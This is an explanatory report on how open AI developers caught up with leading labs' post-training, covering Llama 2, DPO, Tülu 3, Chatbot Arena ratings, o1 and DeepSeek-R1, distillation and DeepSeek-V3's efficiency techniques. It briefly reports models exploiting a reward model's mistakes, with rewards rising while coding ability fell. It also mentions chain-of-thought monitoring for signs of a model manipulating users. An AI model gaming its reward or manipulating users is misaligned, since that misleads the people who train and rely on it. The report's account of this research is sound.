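### Paying for human comparisons

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2's weights with an unusually full description of its post-training. Meta began with public instruction data but got better results after replacing millions of those examples with 27,540 high-quality ones from its own vendors. When the team checked 180 examples by hand, the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so Meta shifted more effort to having people compare pairs of model answers, and collected 1,418,091 such comparisons.

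Meta also explained that it trained five successive versions of the chat model, using new comparisons that arrived every week. It needed fresh comparisons for each version because a reward model becomes less accurate when the chat model starts writing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For the first four versions, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and is then trained on the one the reward model scores highest. It added PPO for the fifth. One version became worse at writing rhyming poems because Meta had trained it only on answers from the version just before. Meta fixed this by including the best answers from all earlier versions.

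Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and published the proportions of data used for each. Half of the data for the helpfulness model came from Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, and the rest from its safety comparisons and public datasets. Without these details, a follower could have spent weeks finding suitable proportions by trial and error. But Meta did not release its comparisons, and its reward models were still improving as it added more of them.

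Collecting that many comparisons is expensive even at low wages. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts and judged conversations that averaged about four turns. If each comparison took five minutes and the annotators earned $15 an hour, the rate Gudibande and colleagues paid, the wages would come to about $1.8 million. Meta probably paid considerably more, because companies that supply trained annotators charge more than the wages. By comparison, Alpaca and Vicuna together cost less than $1,000.

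Human raters compared the largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. The Llama model won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. However, the prompts included no coding or reasoning problems, and the pretrained Llama 2 was much worse than GPT-3.5 at coding.

### Training without a reward model

PPO was another obstacle for small groups, since a developer has to run a reward model alongside the chat model and keep the training stable. In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to learn from comparisons without either. It rests on a mathematical result about the PPO objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes drift from a reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best possible model under that objective as

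π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference model (usually the one that has only imitated demonstrations), β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

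−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. The model being trained starts out identical to the reference model, so the initial loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

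*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) reports results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no hyperparameter tuning, so followers no longer needed the leaders' unpublished experience with PPO. In October 2023, *Zephyr* described an open chat model trained with DPO on feedback from another AI model, which meant there was no need to pay human annotators. But Zephyr and similar models did well mainly on tests of chat quality, and still lagged in math and following precise instructions.

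### Tülu 3

The most complete open attempt to catch up came in November 2024 from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and released all their post-training data and code. They first trained on demonstrations for 939,344 prompts, choosing the mixture by building a specialized model for each skill and combining the datasets that worked best. They then applied DPO to up to 354,192 pairs of answers. To make the pairs, they collected answers from several models, often including Tülu itself, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate them for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks such as math problems, rewarding only answers that a program could verify as correct.

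The 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 on 12 tests that Ai2 used during development. Meta's chat version of the same pretrained model averaged 74.1, Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku 75.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 69.6. A later 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 averaged 80.7, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4o. These averages are rough because some models lost many points on particular tests for answers in the wrong format.

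Ai2 also set aside tests that it did not look at during development. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 47.2 on these, and Meta's chat version scored 51.3. Meta's largest lead was on a set of math questions, where Tülu 3 sometimes lost points by writing its answers in the wrong notation. Meta may have used some of these tests in its own development, but Ai2 probably led on the first set partly because it had used those tests while developing Tülu 3.

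The project also shows how much know-how a published formula leaves out. In one set of trials, the starting model scored 55.7. Standard DPO lowered the score slightly, and a variant that corrects for answer length produced scores from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on its settings. Rejection sampling, which had worked well for Meta, brought little benefit for the computing it took, and Lambert and colleagues found that publicly available models often struggled to pick the best answer. They also traced a loss of performance to the way a popular software library averaged errors during training.

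### The gap in users' votes

The best-known measure of chat quality in this period was Chatbot Arena, a website that LMSYS launched in May 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had collected more than 240,000 votes by early 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at over three million a year later. The site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes, with a tie as half a vote, is

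1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of the votes, and a lead of 200 points to 76%.

In November 2024, none of the 50 highest-rated models had publicly available post-training data, so every model with a fully open recipe ranked below 50th. The top 50 included some models with open weights, so models with fully open recipes were further behind the leaders than the best open-weight models were.

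On the same scale, Llama 2's result against ChatGPT in July 2023 equals a lead of about 12 points, which is practically a tie. For late 2024, Ai2 reported results on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed reference model. GPT-4o scored 65% and the largest Tülu 3 model scored 51%, which implies a gap of about 100 points. Meta's chat version of the same pretrained model scored 38.5%, about 190 points behind GPT-4o. However, the judge is an OpenAI model and may favor OpenAI's style. Tülu 3 was also trained using GPT-4o's ratings, which could have raised its score.

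Arena ratings rely on people instead, but style also sways people. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena votes agreed well with experts' judgments, while the crowd workers in the imitation study preferred confident answers that were wrong. Both findings could be true if Arena visitors mostly ask questions that do not expose a model's ignorance. A rating also combines casual conversation with programming, so two models with the same rating can differ greatly in ability. Comparing ratings from different dates is risky too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among Arena's voters, notes that the site's users and its method of pairing models both change over time. An open model's rating could therefore change even if the model stayed the same.

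### Recipes, pretrained models and human data

In early 2023, open chat models trailed OpenAI's mostly because the pretrained models they were built on were weaker. The imitation models had ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and better post-training could not have supplied knowledge that LLaMA lacked. Pretraining also explains GPT-4's lead on exams, which did not depend on human feedback. The pretrained Llama 2 scored 68.9% on MMLU, close to GPT-3.5's 70.0% but far below GPT-4's 86.4%.

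By 2024, developers could download strong pretrained models, and post-training explained more of the remaining difference. Ai2's experiments allow a rough comparison, using the average over its 12 development tests:

| Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the demonstrations from Tülu 2 (2023) with those from Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Adding DPO | 72.6 | 76.2 |
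| Adding reinforcement learning with verified answers | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters, with Tülu 3's demonstrations only | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Better demonstrations and DPO together added 12.6 points, about as much as using a pretrained model almost nine times as large. Most of the gain came from the demonstrations, so the data mixture was probably a more valuable secret than the training algorithm or the number of stages. But Ai2 had chosen its data to do well on these tests, which exaggerates the gain. The pretraining data also mattered. After training on the same demonstrations, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters scored 49.4 on a set of competition math problems, while the slightly larger Llama 3.1 scored 31.5.

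The need for human data was a serious barrier in 2023, but much less so by the end of 2024. When Ai2 compared AI judges, training on GPT-4o's ratings gave an average score of 57.3, and training on ratings from Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download, gave 57.2. A follower could therefore replace most human comparisons with ratings from a model it ran itself. Demonstrations were harder to get without the leaders' products, but the leaders were selling access to models whose output could partly replace the data they withheld. Ai2 used GPT-4o to write many of the demonstrations for Tülu 3, including the math solutions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Python programs.

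A detailed paper on how OpenAI trained ChatGPT might have saved a rich follower like Meta a few months at most. Meta released Llama 2 less than eight months after ChatGPT came out, and even with full instructions it would have needed much of that time to collect human preference comparisons and train five versions of the chat model.

Smaller groups took much longer, mainly because they had to find, generate and test training data. Meta described the whole process in July 2023, yet Tülu 3 appeared 16 months later. If these groups had lacked only the method, they should have caught up in about the time it takes to fine-tune a model. Ai2 used 64 chips to train the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on its demonstrations in 50 hours and run DPO in another 19. The leaders could have shortened the data work considerably by releasing their datasets. Papers like OpenAI's on InstructGPT, which described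 the data without including it, would have helped less.

### Open post-training in 2026

Developers now publish post-training methods in considerable detail, but large-scale reinforcement learning has become much more important since Tülu 3. Ai2 stopped reinforcement learning on its largest model after 75 steps, or about 140,000 answers at the batch size it used, because it ran short of computing power. Reflection AI's Beam made over 700 times as many attempts at its training tasks in 2026. Reflection explained how it did this, but a small group could not repeat it without thousands of chips and an enormous supply of problems that a program can check. Developers are also less open about data than about methods, and most open-weight releases still do not fully document their data.

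## OpenAI's o1: hidden reasoning and its reproduction

Large-scale reinforcement learning became central to post-training after OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. The model works through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to produce this ability, but withheld the details and hid the chain of thought from users. About four months later, DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in math and programming and explained how it had trained the model.

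### What OpenAI disclosed

In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its chain of thought more productively. During training, o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the first one failed. On the 2024 AIME, a math exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

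Two graphs showed o1's accuracy on the AIME rising steadily with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and with the compute o1 used to think before answering. Like the scaling curve in the GPT-4 report, the graphs showed rivals that a larger investment would probably pay off, but they also showed what to invest in.

OpenAI did not reveal the learning algorithm, the training problems, how it scored o1's attempts, or how much compute it had used. It published a few complete chains of thought as examples, but otherwise showed users only a summary written by the model. API customers still had to pay for the hidden text, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

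OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs that, for example, a model was manipulating the user. It argued that this would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies. It did not want to show users text that might violate those policies. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", so it hid the text at least partly because it expected the text to help its competitors.

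### Guessing at the method

A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University began trying to reproduce o1 as soon as it came out, and in October described its first four weeks of work in *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024). The team started with the eight chains of thought that OpenAI had published. They counted words and lines, and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to go through the reasoning. Harder problems had longer chains, and words like "wait" and "alternatively" often appeared where o1 reconsidered its approach.

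The team concluded that it needed training examples that included mistakes and corrections, and tried four ways of making them:

- building a tree of possible reasoning steps, scoring each step with a second model, and writing out a path that included some of the dead ends
- letting a model choose at each point whether to continue, go back, reflect or stop
- having one model reason while another criticized it
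- asking people to write down everything they thought while solving a problem

On MATH, a set of competition problems, fine-tuning on 327 examples that included mistakes and their corrections gave scores about 8% higher than fine-tuning on direct solutions. OpenAI had reported a larger gain, from 60% for GPT-4o to 95% for o1.

Others also expected search to be important. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) set out a four-part plan for reproducing o1: preparing the model, designing rewards, search, and learning. It recommended "dense" rewards, which give a model feedback throughout its solution, not just at the end.

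OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged this. The highest AIME score it reported, 93%, came from having o1 answer each problem 1,000 times and choosing among the answers with a "learned scoring function". Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had also used such a function to train o1. It may have, and it may also have used tree search, so these teams were not necessarily wrong about o1. But they spent time on complicated methods that a follower turned out not to need.

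### DeepSeek's simpler method

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, along with a paper that it later expanded, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It had first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 without any worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek instructed the model only to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each in a marked section.

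A program rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers and for following this format. It checked math answers against known solutions and ran code on a set of tests. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically.

DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a network's mistakes. This later happened when it used a reward model to make R1 more helpful. The rewards kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell.

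### How GRPO works

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in a 2024 paper. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, normally needs an additional network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. That prediction is difficult when the model may revise its reasoning halfway through a long chain of thought. GRPO doesn't need this network because it has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers.

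If the model gives G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

DeepSeek used 16 answers per question. Suppose four are correct and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are

- correct answers: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.73
- wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58.

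Training makes the whole text of each correct answer, including the reasoning, more likely, and the whole text of each wrong answer less likely. If going back to check a step tends to lead to correct answers, the model will do it more often without being told to.

On a harder question, where only one of the model's 16 answers is correct, that answer has an advantage of 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer therefore needs problems that its model can solve only some of the time.

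For each question, GRPO adjusts the model to increase the average over the group of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i.

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much the model can gain from a single answer. If ε is 0.2, for example, making a correct answer 50% more likely counts for no more than making it 20% more likely. As in PPO, the last term penalizes drift from a reference model.

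Getting good results took more than knowing the formula. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, and reports that a lower value can make the model worse and a higher one can make training unstable. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps to keep the penalty from holding the model too close to its starting point.

### R1-Zero and R1

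R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Its chains of thought also grew longer, and words associated with reconsidering, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. R1-Zero had developed much of the behavior that Qin and colleagues had tried to put into their training examples.

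The training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in all. This is 38 times as many as Ai2 used for its largest Tülu 3 model and about a twentieth as many as Reflection AI later used for Beam.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, rewritten to be more readable. The resulting model scored only 59.0% on the AIME, and reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 74.0%. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with more reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

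The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. On the 2025 exam, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 about 80%. R1 was further behind in other areas. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it answered 30% of questions correctly, while o1 answered 47%. It also scored three points below o1 on the ECI.

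*DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of post-training at $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Those chip-hours were about 5% of what DeepSeek had used to train V3. The figure leaves out earlier experiments on smaller models, so it greatly understates the cost of finding the method.

### What DeepSeek tried without success

DeepSeek had tried scoring individual steps too. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic judgments were unreliable, and human ones would have been too slow to collect on a large scale. The model could also learn to exploit the scores. DeepSeek found step-by-step scoring useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computing during training.

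DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind had used in its Go-playing program AlphaGo. This method explores possible continuations and uses a second network to estimate which are promising. A language model has far more possible continuations at each point than a Go player has moves, so DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore. The search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. Training the second network to judge unfinished reasoning was also difficult.

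The method that eventually worked also failed at first. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked only when DeepSeek used larger models, with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. A follower that tested the idea on small models to save money, as developers usually do, could easily have concluded that it did not work. OpenAI could have prevented this mistake by publishing results for several model sizes.

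DeepSeek did not say how long it spent on any of these attempts, and it cautioned that its failures did not prove the methods could never work. The failures do show that even a very capable follower had to test ideas that a paper from OpenAI could have helped it rule out.

### Parallel work at other labs

The table compares the dates of the main reasoning models with those of o1-preview (the early version that OpenAI released when it announced o1) and the full o1. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI. Those for Kimi k1.5 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) and Alibaba's QwQ-32B come from the references in *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026).

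| Model | Developer | Released | After o1-preview | After the full o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | – | – |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 17, 2024 | 96 days | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 130 days | 34 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January version) | Google | January 21, 2025 | 131 days | 35 days |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | January 2025 | About 4 months | About 1 month |
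| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 165 days | 69 days |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | March 2025 | About 6 months | About 3 months |

The delay after o1-preview better measures how long followers took, because OpenAI had already described the approach and reported the full o1's scores in September.

Moonshot's report on Kimi k1.5, subtitled "Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs", came out in the same month as DeepSeek's paper, so Moonshot had almost certainly developed its model without reading about R1. Google's model followed R1 by a day, too soon to have been based on it. Several labs released reasoning models at nearly the same time, which suggests that OpenAI's announcement of o1 and existing research were enough for a strong lab to work out the rest.

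Some may have been close even earlier. A second paper from the Shanghai project, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), covers the period up to November 22, ten weeks after o1's announcement. It mentions claims by DeepSeek, Kimi and others to have reproduced o1's abilities.

A shortage of chips probably did not hold DeepSeek back. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including pretraining, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

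### Learning from a model's outputs

Distillation can partly replace a paper on how to build a reasoning model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a math model with 72 billion parameters on tens of thousands of solutions derived from o1. It solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME exams, while o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini, a smaller model in the same series, solved 21. Simple fine-tuning had brought the model to about o1-preview's level on this test, though the one-problem difference between them means little. Huang and colleagues warned that many groups were relying on distillation without saying so, which made it hard to tell who had independently rediscovered the method.

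It therefore matters how much of R1's ability came from OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it used to pretrain V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said it had not added such text deliberately. But V3's pretraining data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. By this account, R1-Zero can't have learned to reason from o1's chains of thought, although it may have benefited from earlier OpenAI models' answers.

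DeepSeek ran another test with a seven-billion-parameter math model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, also before o1. Alibaba's own post-trained version solved 7.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, while the version DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning solved 22.3%. So a small model could benefit from reinforcement learning if it was already good enough at math.

To directly measure the value of reasoning text, DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without any reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

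| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from R1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

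Of the two models with 32 billion parameters, the one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, while the one that only imitated R1's solutions solved 72.6%. For a developer with a model this size, access to good chains of thought was much more useful than knowing how to produce them.

Distillation worked less well on GPQA, which also requires scientific knowledge. The smallest Qwen model solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored far below it on GPQA. Like the models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023, it could copy a way of answering more easily than acquire the knowledge behind it, though in this case the way of answering was itself a valuable ability.

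### Anthropic's accusation

In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling from Claude's outputs. MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, the most of the three, according to Anthropic's disclosure as reported in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

Epoch AI estimates that these exchanges could have given MiniMax 100 billion tokens. Distilling R1 took about four billion, so this would be enough to make a significant difference to post-training. However, the exchange figures come from a competitor, and they don't show how much of the text MiniMax used or how much its models improved. The accusation also concerns Claude, so it is not evidence about how DeepSeek reproduced o1.

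It is difficult to tell from a model's behavior whether it was trained by distillation. Denain and Wu mention a finding that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often calls itself Claude. They consider this weak evidence of distillation, because GLM-5 could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower reach a given level of ability with several times less compute. For the Qwen models, the reduction in pretraining compute appears to be several-fold on GPQA but at least a hundredfold on MATH. This gap suggests that an estimate based on a single test can be very misleading.

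Broader tests suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, a fully open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can account for at most that sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI takes to be distilled from larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters than the originals. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but GPT-5 mini did considerably worse on some benchmarks.

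One of these figures is a saving in data and the other a saving in model size, and neither converts neatly into compute. Distilled models may also do unusually well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. Very small models can't learn to do everything a large one can, and a leader can keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers. Followers would still need their own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of task. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could considerably narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

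### Which omission mattered most

The learning algorithm was probably the least important thing OpenAI withheld. PPO had been public since 2017, and so was GRPO by then. When DeepSeek compared them on math problems, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but almost as well after careful tuning. OpenAI could have saved followers more effort by explaining how it scored o1's attempts. If it rewarded only correct final answers, saying so in one sentence would have spared many of them the work on tree search and step-by-step scores.

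The training tasks were harder to replace. In the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the key was hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute, rather than large amounts of human annotation. DeepSeek's collection included 26,000 math problems, 22,000 science questions, 17,000 programming contest problems and 15,000 logic puzzles.

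Many of these came from public exams and contests, but some needed extra work. DeepSeek gathered more than 7,600 problems from two programming sites that do not publish their tests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test cases, and DeepSeek kept the cases that correct solutions passed and faulty ones failed. A paper describing OpenAI's tasks would have helped with decisions like these, but DeepSeek would still have had to build the collection itself unless OpenAI had also released its own.

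Good tasks for reinforcement learning are scarcer outside math and contest programming. DeepSeek did little of this training on practical software engineering because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 was only modestly better than V3 at software engineering. A leading lab that has built many good tasks in these areas can keep an advantage even after everyone knows the algorithm.

Hiding o1's reasoning text hurt most smaller followers more than OpenAI's other omissions did. They lacked the compute for millions of attempts, and DeepSeek's comparison shows that they could have gotten better results by imitating good chains of thought. But hiding the text protected OpenAI for only about four months, until DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and fully visible reasoning. Followers could then generate as many chains of thought as their budgets allowed.

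DeepSeek did not need o1's reasoning text, so its delay came from having to find the method, collect the tasks and train the model. The two main reinforcement learning runs took less than 12 days, so full instructions could have saved DeepSeek at most about 118 of the 130 days, even if everything else had been ready in September. The true figure is probably much lower, since DeepSeek still had to prepare the data and test the model. It also built R1 on V3, a pretrained model it had released only 25 days earlier, so finishing V3 probably took up some of the 130 days.

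## Labs that publish everything as a substitute

In its R1 paper, DeepSeek told other followers how to train a reasoning model when OpenAI would not. If followers regularly publish what the leaders keep secret, the leaders' secrecy may do little harm. Two groups of developers might fill the gap. The first releases everything needed to rebuild a model, including its training data. Among its members are Ai2, EleutherAI, the LLM360 project and the Stanford-based Marin project. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also releases small models this way and has written long guides to training them. The second group includes DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai). These companies release weights and explain many of their methods, but do not release their training data.

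Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 releases from both groups against 24 pretraining indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Fully open releases met 16.1 of them on average and open-weight releases only 5.2. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its early models to 3 for the latest one. However, 19 of the 24 indicators concern data or computing, and none concerns post-training, so the score leaves out much of what DeepSeek explains. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a new architecture in detail, including how most of a user's prompt can skip half of the network.

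### Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in late 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 also released 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, the 5.9-trillion-token mixture drawn from them, the code for filtering and training, the training logs, and copies of the model saved at every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

They also explain how Ai2 used small models to make decisions. A small model does no better than chance on hard questions, so its score can't show which of two datasets is better. Ai2 instead measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers, which can rise well before the model starts getting the questions right. Leading labs must solve the same problem but rarely publish how they do it.

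Training Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took 47 of those days. The figure excludes the experiments Ai2 ran to develop the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Another lab could skip many of those experiments, but probably not all. Ai2 says it had to search for new post-training settings for each pretrained model, and it tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning alone.

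After the first release, Ai2 ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. The table compares it with other open models, using scores reported by Ettinger and colleagues.

| Test | Olmo 2 32B | K2-V2 70B (LLM360) | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 32B distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 0.9 | 70.3 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 56.3 |
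| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 36.4 | 64.0 | 57.5 | 67.3 | 61.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.1 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.4 | 57.7 | 68.1 | 37.3 | 23.8 |

The first three models are fully open, and the other two are open-weight. Olmo 3.1 Think beat Alibaba's Qwen 3 on 7 of the 16 tests in the full comparison. Its main weakness was science. In math, it was about a year behind closed models, since OpenAI's o1 had solved about 80% of the 2025 AIME problems.

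Olmo 3 Think used about a sixth as many training tokens as Qwen 3. Both models have 32 billion parameters, so its pretraining also took about a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI wrote that it outperformed the best open-weight models of its size, but Ettinger and colleagues say only that it narrowed the gap to them.

### DeepSeek-V3's techniques

DeepSeek published several techniques with V3 that make large models cheaper to train and run. One is multi-head latent attention, which it had introduced in V2. To write each new token, a transformer uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. Storing them saves the model from calculating them again, but in long conversations they fill up the chips' memory. Latent attention stores one shorter list, c, and derives the keys and values from it:

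c = W_D h,  k = W_K c,  v = W_V c.

Here h is the layer's representation of a token, k and v are its keys and values, and the three W's are grids of numbers that the model learns in training. The model stores only c and a few numbers that encode the token's position.

AMD's Instella-MoE uses the same method, and the dimensions in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* show how much memory it saves. Each layer has 16 attention heads. With ordinary attention, each head would store 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, or 4,096 per token for the whole layer. Instella-MoE stores 544 (512 + 32), less than a seventh as many. For V3, TechNode (2025) puts the memory at 70 kilobytes per token, as little as a seventh of what competing models need. At that rate, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 7 gigabytes, so one chip can hold several of them.

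DeepSeek also found a better way to spread tokens over the experts. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold them become a bottleneck and the other experts learn little. Developers usually prevented this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias, b. The router gives each expert a score, s, for how well it suits the token. It picks the experts with the highest s + b but weights their outputs by s alone. After each training step, b falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises slightly for underused ones.

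Suppose the router scores one expert at 0.50 and another at 0.48 for a token, but for the past 15 steps it has sent too many tokens to the first and too few to the second. With AMD's adjustment of 0.001 per step, the adjusted scores are 0.485 and 0.495, so the token goes to the second expert. DeepSeek and AMD also kept a small penalty to prevent imbalances within a single text.

V3's third major saving came from low-precision training. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which can double the speed on suitable chips. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, and one unusually large value can push the rest of its group toward zero. DeepSeek limited the loss of accuracy by giving each small block of numbers its own scale and adding up the results at higher precision.

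### Other labs' use of these techniques

AMD copied much of V3's design. Instella-MoE has the same mixture of shared and specialized experts and the same tokenizer. Like V3, it also predicts one token beyond the next during pretraining. AMD could then concentrate on improving the design. It added a gate to latent attention, which raised the average test score from 49.86 to 50.33. It also rearranged the layers so that chips could communicate while calculating, which made pretraining 12.7% faster.

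Moonshot built Kimi K2 on V3's architecture, with more experts. Reflection AI adapted V3's balancing method for Beam.

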